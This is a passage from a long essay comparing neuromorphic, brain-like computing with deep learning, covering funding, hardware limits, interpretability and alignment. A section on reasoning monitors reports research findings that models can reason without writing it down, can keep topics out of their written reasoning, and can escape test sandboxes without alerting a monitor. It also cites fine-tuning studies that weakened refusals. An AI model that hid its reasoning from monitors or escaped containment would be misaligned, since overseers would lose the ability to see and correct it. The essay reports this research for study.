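| IBM, from US defence agencies | $225 million | since 2008 |
| Human Brain Project, all research | €607 million (about $700 million) | 2013–2023 |
| SpiNNcloud | $90 million | since 2021 |
| Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta, capital spending | about $400 billion | 2025 alone |

The first three rows add up to about $1 billion, including all of the Human Brain Project. The four companies in the last row spent that much every day in 2025, mostly on data centres. The $1 billion excludes Intel's own spending on Loihi and the Chinese programmes, but even ten times as much would equal only ten days of the four companies' spending.

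The comparison is weaker evidence about cause than it seems, because companies began building data centres to serve paying customers only after deep learning had proved its value. The sums were much smaller when it pulled ahead in 2012, and it did not win by outspending the brain-inspired projects. AlexNet's creators used two graphics cards that cost a few hundred dollars each, at a time when IBM had been working on its multimillion-dollar DARPA contract for four years. Deep learning did have a large hidden subsidy, in the sense that gamers had already paid for the GPUs' development.

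### What Hala Point could train

Money mattered more after 2012, because larger networks trained on more data kept getting better. Intel's Hala Point gives an idea of how far the largest neuromorphic machines are from that scale. Its advertised speed is 20 quadrillion operations a second, or 2 × 10¹⁶. Training GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, took about 3.14 × 10²³ operations:

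3.14 × 10²³ ÷ 2 × 10¹⁶ = 1.57 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 180 days

Outside estimates put the largest training runs of 2025 at around 5 × 10²⁶ operations. At Hala Point's headline speed, a run of that size would take nearly 800 years. Ten H100 GPUs can perform about as many 8-bit operations a second, and in 2024 xAI trained models on a cluster of 100,000 H100s.

These times are best cases, because the advertised speed appears to include skipped operations. Training GPT-3 would take between 13 and 26 years at Hala Point's capacity of 380 trillion synaptic operations a second, depending on whether each synaptic operation counts as two operations or one. Hala Point has room for about 18 billion weights at eight bits each, so storing GPT-3's 175 billion weights alone would take ten machines. Training also requires storage for intermediate results and more than eight bits of precision for the weights.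 Hala Point's inability to train GPT-3 is not an engineering failure, because Intel built it for research on other kinds of computation.

### Counting neurons and scoring tasks

Neuromorphic projects have usually described their progress by the number of neurons in their machines. IBM compared its simulations to a cat's brain, and Intel compared Hala Point to an owl's. *China Builds World's Largest Neuromorphic Supercomputer* (Pereira, 2025) introduces the Darwin Monkey by its household-level power use and its billions of neurons. Deep learning researchers instead competed on shared tasks, with the same data and scoring. AlexNet had about 650,000 neurons. Two years later a single TrueNorth chip had a million, but in 2016 IBM was still testing its best published networks for the chip on small image and sound datasets.

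The neuron counts need checking. In a 2025 *Nature* review that plots neuromorphic systems by number of neurons, Kudithipudi and colleagues expected systems with more than 10 billion to be available by 2026. In one sense, such a system was already on sale in 2024, when eeNews Europe's *World’s largest neuromorphic supercomputer aims at 10bn neurons* reported that SpiNNcloud offered machines of up to 1,440 boards. With 48 chips per board, 152 cores per chip and 1,000 neurons per core, the largest would have 10.5 billion neurons. Hector Gonzalez, who was SpiNNcloud's co-chief executive, is one of the review's authors.

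Nobody appears to have built such a machine by early December 2026. The largest is still the one in Dresden, which is half that size.

BeBeez's *SpiNNcloud to deploy world’s largest neuromorphic supercomputer at Leipzig University* (2025) describes a machine with 656,640 cores that would simulate at least 10.5 billion neurons, or 16,000 per core. A core has 128 kilobytes of memory, so each neuron would get about eight bytes for its state, synapses and share of the program. Sandia News gives a more believable ratio for Sandia's own SpiNNaker2 machine, which has 175 million neurons on 24 boards, or about 1,000 per core. At that ratio, the Leipzig machine would hold about 0.66 billion neurons. The 10.5 billion figure matches the largest system on SpiNNcloud's price list, which is 16 times the size of the Leipzig machine, so the report probably gave the larger system's capacity by mistake.

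SpiNNcloud has made about 70,000 chips, according to Peddie. At 152,000 neurons each, they could hold 10.6 billion neurons, but the company has spread its machines across many customers. In November 2025 it ranked a system of 393 million neurons among the world's four largest neuromorphic platforms (SpiNNcloud, 2025), which shows that few machines came near the forecast.

The forecast was therefore wrong or only nominally right, and meeting it would have proved little. Kudithipudi and colleagues themselves write that comparing neuron counts with those of animal brains understates what is special about neuromorphic computing.

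### The "AlexNet moment"

In the same review, Kudithipudi and colleagues argue that neuromorphic computing is close to an "AlexNet moment", a breakthrough that would convince outsiders. Deep learning also had long periods of limited success, and convolutional networks matured on the modest task of reading handwritten digits. They suggest that the neuromorphic breakthrough might also come from a small machine, since AlexNet needed only two GPUs.

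This is a sensible reading of the history, and it undermines the emphasis on billions of neurons. But AlexNet persuaded people because it won a public contest by a wide margin and any laboratory with a graphics card could check the result. Neuromorphic computing has nothing comparable to ImageNet. Its common set of tests, NeuroBench, dates only from 2023, and in 2026 Peddie's *Neuromorphic, the other AI processor* still listed the lack of standard benchmarks among the field's weaknesses.

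One reason for this, according to Kudithipudi and colleagues, is that the tasks that should suit brain-like machines best, such as lifelong learning or learning from very few examples, are hard to divide into a series of increasingly difficult tests. They also compare their field with quantum computing, which has attracted billions of dollars partly because of a mathematical result, Shor's algorithm, that promises a great speed-up at factoring large numbers. Neuromorphic computing has no such theorem about an important problem. Its supporters can point to the human brain as proof that efficient intelligence is possible, but that does not establish which of the brain's features a chip should copy.

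### Ordinary chips took over the useful ideas

Ordinary AI chips have adopted much of what neuromorphic designers were offering, most clearly low-precision arithmetic. TrueNorth's weights took only a few values, and engineers working on conventional chips also found that trained networks tolerate low-precision numbers. NVIDIA's H100 can calculate with 8-bit numbers and its Blackwell chips with 4-bit ones.

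The industry has adopted sparsity less completely. In 2020 Hooker noted that researchers could remove many of a network's connections with little loss, but that the hardware of the time could not benefit when the removed connections were scattered at random. She expected later chips to correct this. Mixture-of-experts models, such as the larger SpikingBrain, reduce computation in another way, by using only some of their weights for each token. Scholze and colleagues see this as a move towards the way neuromorphic chips operate. They consider GPUs badly suited to such irregular work and see an opening for SpiNNaker2.

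Companies also sell chips that keep memory close to computation but don't use spikes. GPU makers mount stacks of memory in the same package as the processor. The American company Groq went further, with chips that keep a model's weights beside the arithmetic circuits, as NorthPole does. In December 2025 NVIDIA licensed Groq's technology in a deal that the press valued at about $20 billion.

Neuromorphic chips have also adopted ideas from conventional deep learning hardware. NorthPole has no spikes, Loihi 2's spikes can carry numbers, and every SpiNNaker2 core contains a grid of multiply-accumulate units. The features still specific to neuromorphic chips, all-or-nothing spikes and on-chip learning, have contributed least to the field's best results on deep networks.

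This borrowing helps explain why neuromorphic hardware did not catch up, since each idea that worked soon appeared in a rival product. It can't explain how deep learning initially got ahead, because the graphics cards that trained AlexNet used 32-bit arithmetic, saved little work when values were zero and kept their data in separate memory chips.

### What the companies have sold

Customers' purchases are a rough test of whether neuromorphic chips offer something ordinary ones lack. According to Peddie, BrainChip, an Australian-listed company, was the first to sell a neuromorphic processor commercially. Its Akida design, introduced in 2021, runs both spiking networks and ordinary convolutional ones. BrainChip reported revenue of about $5 million in 2022 but only about $0.4 million in 2024, when it lost more than $20 million. It planned to make its next chip, the AKD1500, in volume in 2026.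 This year it has announced a strategic customer for the chip, along with partnerships and the sponsorship of a competition for autonomous vehicles, but such announcements are weak evidence of sales.

Rain AI, a Californian start-up founded in 2017 as Rain Neuromorphics, planned chips that would imitate the brain with memristors. Sam Altman invested in it, and in 2019 OpenAI signed a non-binding agreement to buy $51 million of its chips. Rain later moved towards more conventional digital circuits with memory beside them. In 2025, the press reported that the company was looking for a buyer after a planned $150 million funding round fell through.

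Innatera has chosen a narrower market, processing signals from sensors on very little power. Its Pulsar chip, introduced in 2025, combines analogue spiking circuits with a conventional controller. The evidence on energy is strongest for sensor applications. Peddie expects neuromorphic processors to succeed most in devices like these in the long term, and to complement other AI hardware in the near term.

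SpiNNcloud has gone in the opposite direction, towards data centres, and no longer mentions the brain when describing itself. In October 2026 it renamed itself Sparxity and now calls its products "sparse-native" computing (Sparxity, 2026). Peddie (2026), in *Sparxity brings sparse computing to Jülich*, reports that the company has installed a machine with 656,640 cores at the Jülich Supercomputing Centre and is expanding from neuromorphic computing into running AI models. It reports 12 racks in use and 30 customers. That makes it one of the field's more successful companies, though the customers named so far are mainly universities and public research centres. In 2025 Mayr, who founded the company, told L-IZ that the system was about 18 times as energy-efficient as an NVIDIA board on standard language models. His own team later measured the chip using four times as much energy as an NVIDIA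 A100 on a large matrix multiplication.

Investors still fund brain-inspired computing. Naveen Rao, who had sold AI companies to Intel and Databricks, founded Unconventional AI in 2025 to build hardware that would approach the brain's energy efficiency, partly by using the physics of its circuits to calculate. That December it raised $475 million at a valuation of $4.5 billion. The round was twice what US defence agencies had given IBM's brain-inspired work since 2008.

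### Was it a fair trial?

Supporters of neuromorphic computing reply that nobody has tried it with comparable resources. Hooker warns that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware, and Kudithipudi and colleagues believe that the lack of a mathematical proof of an advantage has held back investment. The reply is convincing about efficiency. SpiNNaker's transistors were about ten times as wide as those of the GPUs that beat it, and a company that sold millions of neuromorphic chips could afford newer manufacturing, better software and cheaper memory, any of which might change the energy comparisons.

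A lack of specialized hardware is a weaker explanation for the gap in learning. Researchers could test a better learning rule for spiking neurons without a special chip, because they can simulate spiking networks on ordinary GPUs. A demonstration the size of AlexNet would now cost very little. Academic groups have had the means to attempt one for more than a decade, but their most accurate spiking networks still come from backpropagation or from copying the weights of an ordinary network.

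Past failures don't rule out a good local learning rule, since the brain appears to learn without exact backpropagation. Pagkalos and Poirazi's experiments also show that the methods are still improving. A useful test would be to train a spiking language model from scratch with one of the newer rules, using the same text and the same amount of computing as an ordinary model. If the two models performed equally well, the remaining argument would be about energy and price. If the spiking model did much worse, it would be hard to blame a shortage of neuromorphic chips.

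## Would brain-like systems be easier to interpret?

Neuromorphic projects have not produced more capable AI, but brain-like machines might still have an advantage if they were easier to understand than ordinary networks. Nobody can yet fully explain how a large language model reaches its answers. Interpretability is the study of what a trained network computes internally. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro, 2026) describes the field's most ambitious branch as the search for the components whose activity causes a particular behaviour.

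### What researchers need from a machine

Interpretability work on ordinary networks relies on four abilities that GPUs provide almost for free:

- Researchers can read every weight and every activation, meaning the number that each unit outputs.
- They can repeat a run and get the same result. GPUs sometimes add numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding, but researchers can switch this off.
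- They can edit one part, such as setting a neuron's output to zero, and run the same input again. Any change in the answer comes from that neuron.
- They can copy the network, so that many groups study the same object and nobody's experiment damages the original.

Neuromorphic systems provide these abilities to very different degrees.

| System | Read everything | Repeat a run exactly | Edit one part and rerun | Copy |
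|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrueNorth | Yes, in IBM's simulator | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| SpiNNaker | Yes | Not guaranteed | Yes, but small effects may get lost among differences between runs | Yes, though copies match only statistically |
| BrainScaleS | Weights yes, neuron voltages and circuit properties only approximately | No, because of electrical noise | Yes, but only by averaging many runs | Weights yes, but they need retraining on the new chip |
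| Loihi with learning on | Yes, but the weights keep changing | Yes, from a saved starting state and the same input | Yes, but the edited network may go on to learn different things | Yes, but copies diverge as they learn |
| Memristor arrays | Approximately | No | Approximately, because writing a value is imprecise | Approximately, and the copies then drift |

TrueNorth is as easy to inspect as a GPU, since neither using spikes nor keeping memory beside computation makes a chip hard to inspect. The difficulties come from the other two ideas that designers borrow from the brain, analogue physics and on-chip learning. SpiNNaker is a special case because unsynchronised clocks and dropped spikes make its runs differ from one another.

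Noise slows inspection but doesn't make it impossible. Suppose that removing a neuron lowers an output by 1%, while the output varies between runs with a standard deviation of 5%. Two runs would reveal the effect on a repeatable machine, but a noisy machine requires averaging many runs with the neuron and many without it. With n runs of each kind, the difference between the averages has a standard error of 5% × √(2/n), so the effect is twice the standard error when n is about 200. BrainScaleS-2 can classify 85,000 small images a second, so it could do all 400 runs in about 5 milliseconds. One memristor experiment took readings a tenth of a second apart, and at that rate the runs would take at least 40 seconds for each neuron tested.

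### Mortal computation

In 2022 Geoffrey Hinton used the term "mortal computation" for an extreme case in which nobody can separate what a machine has learned from the machine itself. Kleiner (2024), in *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation*, contrasts this with ordinary computers, where every processor of a given type carries out the same fixed instructions, so a program or a set of weights works on any of them. Hinton calls this knowledge immortal because it survives the loss of any one machine.

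Mortal computation does not separate software from hardware. The machine learns by using whatever properties its own hardware has, including some its builders have never measured. The learned weights are therefore useful only on that device, and in Hinton's words the computation "dies with the hardware".

For example, suppose a synapse circuit delivers 10% less current than its designers intended, and training raises the stored weight from 20 to 22 to compensate. Anyone who reads the 22 without measuring the circuit will overestimate the connection's strength, and copying the 22 to an accurate circuit will make the connection 10% too strong. A network can contain millions of such adjustments, many of which compensate for several faults at once.

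BrainScaleS is only partly mortal in Hinton's sense. Its weights are digital, calibration measures the largest differences between circuits, and a network can adapt to a new chip in some tens of training cycles. A memristor array that learned on the chip would come closer, because both its weights and its faults would be physical properties that change over time.

Kleiner points out that Hinton's idea of mortal computation has two readings. The first is that a mortal computation is an ordinary computation that outsiders do not fully know, so enough measurement would make it possible to copy. The second is that it depends on physical processes that no conventional computer could carry out. Nothing measured on the chips in the table requires this stronger reading, and the practical obstacle to copying them is the number of measurements needed.

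Hinton proposed passing on a mortal machine's knowledge by distillation, in which a second machine trains on the first one's answers. This does little for interpretability, because the second machine may reach the same answers by a different method. A researcher who studies the second machine could therefore learn nothing about how the first one works.

*Mortal Computation* (2023) argues that artificial general intelligence may need this kind of hardware, though it acknowledges that the idea might at first seem foolhardy because such programs could be brittle. If the argument is right, the most capable brain-like machines would also be among the hardest to inspect.

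### Sparse activity

The best argument that brain-like systems would be easier to interpret is that brains and spiking chips have sparse activity, meaning that only a few of their neurons are active at once. In ordinary language models, most neurons are polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several unrelated things. The leading explanation, called superposition, is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it has to spread each concept over many of them. If only a few neurons can be active at a time, each has to specialise, which might make it easier to read.

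*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) tested the effect of sparsity in a small five-layer language model trained on simple children's stories. In every layer, the model calculates the outputs of 8,192 neurons, keeps the eight largest and sets the rest to zero. To score a neuron, a larger language model wrote a description of it based on the passages that activated it most, then used only that description to guess which of 20 new passages would activate the neuron. Half of them did, so guessing at random would score 0.5.

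| Model | Neurons per layer | Average score of 100 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, eight neurons active | 8,192 | 0.866 |
| Dense, equally good at predicting text | 1,024 | 0.605 |
| Dense, same number of neurons | 8,192 | 0.667 |

The last row shows that extra neurons alone bring little improvement. The sparse model was also easier to analyze. After a sentence about a hungry boy called Jack looking for something to do, it gave the word "eat" a probability of 0.98. Eleven neurons were enough to reproduce 95% of that probability with all the others set to zero. One of the eleven responded to hunger. When the team set it to a strongly negative value, "eat" became much less likely, and unrelated verbs such as "spin" became more likely. In 14 of 15 further examples, fewer than 50 neurons gave the same accuracy, with a median of 12.

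Sparse connections help too. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that models with most of their weights forced to zero carried out simple tasks with circuits about 16 times smaller than those of dense models that predicted text about equally well. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds explanations for many single weights in such models, far more often than in dense ones.

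All of these are ordinary networks without spikes, so the benefit does not require a brain-like chip. But the sparse model needed eight times as many neurons per layer as the dense model that predicted text equally well. GPUs save little work when scattered neurons are silent, so companies have little reason to add the extra neurons. A chip that used almost no energy on silent neurons would give them a reason, but it would also have to store the extra weights, and on-chip memory is the scarcest resource in neuromorphic designs.

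Existing spiking models are also far less sparse than Korznikov and colleagues' model, in which about 0.1% of the neurons in a layer were active at a time. In SpikingBrain's smaller model, about 82% of the signals produced at least one spike. Moderate sparsity may not be enough to give each neuron a single meaning. Korznikov and colleagues cite an earlier attempt to reduce neurons' average activity, whose creators warned that the less active neurons might still have several meanings, and evidence that the active units in mixture-of-experts models remain polysemantic.

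*The Dragon Hatchling* (2025) describes a more brain-like language model that combines linear attention with Hebbian learning, and reports sparse activity and synapses that respond to a single concept. The model runs in a form adapted to GPUs, so the results are evidence about a brain-inspired design, not about neuromorphic hardware.

Hierarchical structure, like sparsity, might make systems easier to interpret. Kudithipudi and colleagues argue in their *Nature* review that hierarchical systems can separate complicated inputs into levels, and that this makes the processes at each level easier to explain. They cite no experiment for the second claim, and researchers still find conventional image networks difficult to explain even though these already have a hierarchy. A hierarchy would help most if engineers knew in advance what each level did. They know this for a chip such as Tianjic running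 five separate networks, but not for one large network that learned its own levels.

### Experiments on spiking networks

There is much less research on explaining spiking networks than on explaining conventional ones. *Feature Attribution Explanations for Spiking Neural Networks* (2023) found only two major earlier works. Most methods try to show which parts of an input mattered. The Spike Activation Map, for example, assumes that spikes arriving in quick succession contribute most to a decision, so it adds up each neuron's recent input spikes and draws the result as a map over the image. *A Novel Explainable Out-of-Distribution Detection Approach for Spiking Neural Networks* (2022), which describes this method, calls spiking networks "inherently opaque", like conventional ones.

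All-or-nothing spikes make one kind of explanation easier. Kar, Lorini and Masquelier (2026), in *Binary Spiking Neural Networks as Causal Models*, trained a binary spiking network to read handwritten digits and rewrote its activity as a set of logical statements. A solver, a program that searches for values satisfying such statements, can then look for a set of pixels whose values guarantee the network's answer, whatever the other pixels are.

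Suppose a neuron has three on-off inputs with weights 3, 1 and −1 and spikes when their total is at least 2. With only the first two inputs on, the total is 4, so it spikes. As long as the first input stays on, the total can't fall below 3 − 1 = 2, so the neuron spikes whatever the other inputs do. The first input is therefore a complete explanation, and the second is irrelevant. Kar and colleagues show that their explanations never contain completely irrelevant features, a guarantee that SHAP, a popular method for dividing credit among inputs, does not give. But the digit task is small, and the time such solvers need can grow steeply with network size. Researchers can also make ordinary networks binary, so the advantage comes from the simplicity of the signals.

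*Rare Events, Real Signals* (2026), by researchers in Greece and at Harvard Medical School, is the most direct test of whether neuroscience's methods work on spiking networks. The researchers trained a spiking network with 11.2 million weights to sort photographs into 100 categories, with 72% accuracy. They recorded its spikes while showing it 10,000 test images for four time steps each. For each neuron, they then found the neurons in the previous layer whose spikes coincided with its own more often than expected by chance. Between 7% and 14% of pairs met this criterion, depending on the layer.

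A neuron's chance of firing depended on how many members of its group fired together. It stayed silent in most time steps, and its chance of firing rose steeply only during the largest 8% or so of these joint events. In the deeper layers, those events also carried the most reliable information about the image's category. The team found similar response curves in recordings from the visual cortex of five mice. Randomly permuting the trained weights within each layer destroyed these responses, so learning had produced them.

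This shows that the methods transfer, but it is weaker evidence that they help explain the network. The equation of a spiking neuron already predicts, roughly, a steep rise after enough inputs arrive together, and the team concentrated on neurons whose responses fitted that shape well. The analysis is also correlational, and the researchers say they still need to disturb particular groups of neurons to learn what they do. Knowing that a neuron needs a large part of its group to fire does not reveal what the group represents or why the network confuses one category with another.

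Nobody appears to have applied the same interpretability test to a spiking network and an ordinary one of the same accuracy, a comparison that would settle the question. The scoring method of Korznikov and colleagues would suit it, and the experiment would need only GPUs.

### Timing and lasting states

An ordinary unit produces one number for each input, while a spiking neuron produces a pattern in time. Over 20 time steps, a neuron can produce about a million different spike patterns but only 21 different totals. A researcher who records only firing rates sees the totals, and would miss the order of firing that encoded a smell in the network on Loihi and the first-spike times that encoded digits on BrainScaleS-2.

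Spike timing also makes the effect of a weight harder to interpret. For example, a neuron might lose half its potential at each step, gain 1 from each incoming spike and fire at 1.4. Two spikes in consecutive steps raise it to 0.5 + 1 = 1.5, and it fires. If the spikes arrive two steps apart, it reaches only 0.25 + 1 = 1.25 and does not fire, even though the weights are the same. To explain such a network, a researcher has to test the effect of delaying spikes as well as removing them.

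Small changes can abruptly alter the output. If each weight in the example falls by 7%, to 0.93, the potential after the consecutive spikes reaches only 1.395 and the output spike disappears. *Causal pieces* (2025) identifies these jumps as the reason mathematicians have struggled to analyse what spiking networks can compute. They also complicate interpretability, because many standard methods estimate an input's importance from the slope of the output. *Forward-Forward Learning achieves Highly Selective Latent Representations for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) notes that such methods "remain elusive" for spiking systems, with only a handful available. Surrogate slopes would give an estimate, but for a smoothed network rather than the one that actually runs.

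Lasting states also make past behaviour harder to reproduce. A standard language model's answer depends on its fixed weights and the text it is given, so an investigator who saves both can recreate the situation. The behaviour of a machine that learns as it runs depends on every input since it was switched on. To find out why it made a mistake in March, an investigator would need its state at the time. Saving the roughly 18 gigabytes of synapse memory in Intel's Hala Point once a second would produce about 1.6 petabytes a day. On a chip whose runs repeat exactly, such as Loihi, one saved state and a record of all later inputs would be enough. SpiNNaker and the analogue chips could not replay the record exactly.

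Even when a model's weights are fixed, its running state can make it hard to see which earlier words it used. Standard attention gives researchers a rough view of those words. The fixed-size summaries in the Loihi 2 language model and SpikingBrain do not, so researchers would have to work out what the summaries contain.

### The microprocessor and the worm

Neuroscientists have studied networks of spiking cells for much longer than anyone has studied deep learning, so their results help show how far their methods can go. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried those methods on a system that people already understand completely, the MOS 6502 processor used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. Other researchers had photographed the chip and reconstructed how its 3,510 transistors connect, so Jonas and Kording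 could simulate it perfectly. They treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the equivalent of an animal's behaviours.

They had better access than any neuroscientist has to a brain. They could record every transistor without noise, remove any one of them and repeat each run. The methods found plenty of structure but did not reveal how the chip works:

- An analysis of the wiring sorted the transistors into several types, although the chip has only one physical type.
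- Removing transistors one at a time made no difference in 1,565 cases and stopped all three games in 1,560. The remaining 385 affected only some games, which might suggest that the chip contains a "Donkey Kong transistor". In reality, these transistors perform simple functions such as addition.
- Some transistors switched on at rates closely related to the brightness of the latest pixel, just as neurons in the visual system respond to particular sights. None of the five examples that Jonas and Kording present had a direct role in setting the brightness.
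- Average activity in different areas of the chip had rhythms like those in brain recordings. The rhythms were by-products of the computation.
- A statistical test for influence between areas found some real connections but missed others, including the effect of the accumulator, which stores results, on the neighbouring registers.

The transistors also had weak correlations in pairs and strong ones across the whole chip, which is typical of brain recordings. Systems that work in entirely different ways can therefore produce similar statistics, which is a reason for caution about the resemblance between spiking networks and mouse cortex in *Rare Events, Real Signals*.

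Jonas and Kording accept that a brain is not a processor and that newer methods might do better. They also note that removing transistors would have revealed more if they could have made the chip repeat one operation, such as a single sum. Interpretability researchers can come close to this by writing a prompt that tests one ability. Their methods otherwise resemble those that failed on the processor. Setting a neuron to zero is the same experiment as removing a transistor, and looking for the inputs that activate a neuron most is similar to measuring how a transistor responds to brightness. The study is therefore a warning that perfect access to a network, whether ordinary or brain-like, is useful but does not guarantee that anyone will understand it.

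Biologists published the wiring diagram of the worm *C. elegans* in 1986. They have since explained several of its reflexes, but nobody can yet derive its full range of behaviour from the diagram. Like the fly's, the diagram lacks the strengths of the connections, and the cells also affect one another through chemicals that spread outside the synapses. An engineer inspecting a digital neuromorphic chip would know the connection strengths and would not have to account for such chemicals.

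The fruit-fly model was more successful, but on short paths where the functions of both ends were already clear. Large networks that learn for themselves rarely have such clear starting points.

### Sparse autoencoders

One of the main tools interpretability researchers use to deal with polysemantic neurons is the sparse autoencoder, a small extra network trained on a language model's activations. It converts the activations into a much longer list of numbers, called features, keeps only a few of them above zero, and tries to rebuild the original activations from those few. Ideally, according to *Position* (2025), each feature stands for one concept, so its value shows whether that concept is present. According to *Beyond Black Boxes* (2025), scientists applied sparse autoencoders to neuroscience more than two decades ago.

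In a network with two neurons and three concepts, French text might produce the activations (1, 0), computer code (0, 1) and legal language (0.7, 0.7). Activations of (0.7, 0.7) could then come from either a legal text or a program with French comments. The autoencoder gives the legal reading because that requires one feature instead of two. This reading is usually reasonable, since most texts involve few of all possible concepts, but it can be wrong.

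Recent tests have shown that the guesses are often wrong. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested autoencoders on artificial activations built from known features. Three of four leading designs recovered only 7% to 9% of those features, even though their reconstructions accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. The paper also compared normal autoencoders on real activations with versions that had part of the system restricted to random values.

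| Test | Partly random version | Fully trained version |
|---|---|---|
| How well descriptions match features | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Finding a concept from a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing behaviour by editing features | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The usual tests therefore cannot show whether an autoencoder has found the concepts that a model uses. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) adds that the features are only one way to divide up a model's activity, so two researchers could arrive at different, equally valid lists of features.

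Researchers could check interpretability methods against the sparse language model, because its creators knew which neurons produced each output. An autoencoder's features scored 0.465 on average against the true neurons, where 1 means a perfect match in direction. A transcoder, which learns to imitate a layer's whole calculation instead of rebuilding its output, scored 0.709. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) reports that most results in interpretability research concern toy models or small fragments of large ones and depend on a lot of manual work.

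These results are modest, even though researchers can read, repeat, edit and copy everything. The same tools could be less useful on a brain-like machine. An autoencoder needs an enormous number of activations recorded from a network that stays the same, so its features would gradually go out of date if the chip kept learning. On an analogue chip, each new copy of the network might also need a new autoencoder. A digital spiking network with fixed weights would avoid both problems, and researchers could apply the tools to a simulation of it on a GPU.

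### Reasoning in words

Many language models also write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives another view of their workings. Developers often use a second AI model to read this text alongside the first model's actions and flag anything that looks wrong. The written reasoning may not be a complete or faithful account of the computation, but it is in ordinary language, so a monitor can use it without solving the problem of polysemantic neurons.

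*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. One of the pre-release tests behind AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) measured how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing down any steps. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Earlier models had managed only problems that would take about six minutes.

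Recent models can also keep specified topics out of their written reasoning when told to, although they still struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. The institute tested this only with explicit instructions and gives no figures for how often it happens in normal use.

Monitors that see only actions are a weak substitute. AISI told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, closed environments that limit what a program can do. In the weakest sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off the monitor in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with under 15% for earlier models. It refused in 64% of all runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of the total. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off.

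A brain-like system may not produce written reasoning. The smell network on Loihi, or a spiking controller in a drone, turns sensor readings into spikes and spikes into an answer or a movement, without using words. This is a result of the task, and an ordinary network steering a drone wouldn't use words either. A spiking language model such as SpikingBrain can write out its steps, as can the conventional model it was derived from. An emulated human brain could explain itself in speech, but there would be no more reason to trust its explanation than a person's.

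## Would brain-like systems be easier to align?

How easy a brain-like system would be to align depends on whether "brain-like" describes its chip, the way it learns, or a copy of an actual brain. The doubts about interpretability do not settle the question, because a system could be hard to interpret and still pursue the aims people intend.

### Moving a model to a new chip

A digital neuromorphic chip with fixed weights does almost the same calculation as a GPU running the same network. IBM's Granite model scored about as well on NorthPole as the original model, and a language model adapted for Loihi 2 kept its benchmark scores. A model that refuses to help with a crime on a GPU should therefore nearly always refuse on the chip, and one that deceives its users on a GPU will still deceive them.

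Those benchmarks measure ability, and nobody appears to have compared a model's safety behaviour before and after such a move. The comparison would be useful because engineers usually retrain the model during the move, as IBM did with Granite.

Later training can weaken a model's safety behaviour even when it has some other purpose. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed that training on ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than $0.20, made OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo comply with harmful requests it had refused before. Harmless training data also weakened its refusals, though less. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. The model then gave hostile or harmful answers about 20% of the time to a set of questions unrelated to code. The effect disappeared when the users in the examples asked for insecure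 code for a legitimate reason, such as a security class.

These experiments used conventional models, so they are evidence about retraining on any hardware. A company that converts a model for a neuromorphic chip should repeat its safety tests on the converted version. On an analogue machine such as BrainScaleS, where each chip needs its own training, the company would have to test every chip.

### Weights that change after testing

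On-chip learning is the only hardware feature that could matter a great deal for alignment. Loihi can change its synapses while it runs, so the results of a safety test may not hold after the chip has learned more. The risk is small in existing systems, because the networks that learn this way recognise gases or correct a robot arm's movements.

Engineers can limit the change by letting only one layer learn, as in those robot-arm experiments. A company could also save and retest the weights regularly, restoring an earlier version if the results got worse. Both precautions give up some of the benefit of learning, and a capable system that learned throughout its network would be much harder to contain. The best-developed argument about such a system comes from Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety.

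### A learner with built-in drives

Byrnes (2025) uses "brain-like AGI" to mean an AI that learns and plans by the same methods as the human brain, on any hardware. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he explicitly excludes spiking networks and brain emulation. Nobody has built brain-like AGI in this sense.

His theory divides the brain into two systems, as Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* explains. The learning system, which includes the cortex, starts with little useful content. It gradually builds a model of the world, makes plans and predicts how well they will turn out. The steering system, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is largely fixed by the genes. Its signals make food rewarding and pain unpleasant, and so determine what the learning system tries to achieve.

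The steering system cannot represent most of what people care about. Someone who makes a mistake in front of an admired colleague feels ashamed, but evolution could not have wired in the concept of a colleague. Byrnes proposes that brain circuits he calls Thought Assessors learn to predict the steering system's reactions from the learning system's current thoughts. For example, a baby laughs at slight danger in a safe setting, as when it is tickled. Over the years, an assessor that predicts laughter could come to respond to a joke or an awkward silence.

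Asterisk cites several findings that fit the theory. A 2023 study found a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, where the theory puts the complicated inherited instructions. Another group found a circuit in the mouse hypothalamus that makes isolation unpleasant and drives the animal to seek company. In young songbirds, dopamine neurons fire according to how closely a note matches the song of an older bird. These results are good evidence that brains contain many specialised reward signals, but they do not establish that Thought Assessors exist. The Asterisk writer, who proposed a related idea in 2016, acknowledges that the details are far from validated. Evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker reject the premise that the cortex starts out nearly blank.

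In AI terms, Byrnes is describing model-based reinforcement learning, in which a system uses its model of the world to predict the results of possible actions and chooses those it expects to bring the most reward. A programmer would write the reward function, the code that determines what counts as reward. Byrnes (2026), in *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, argues that the wrong reward function would produce a machine indifferent to human welfare, and that nobody knows the right one.

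### Two routes to safe motives

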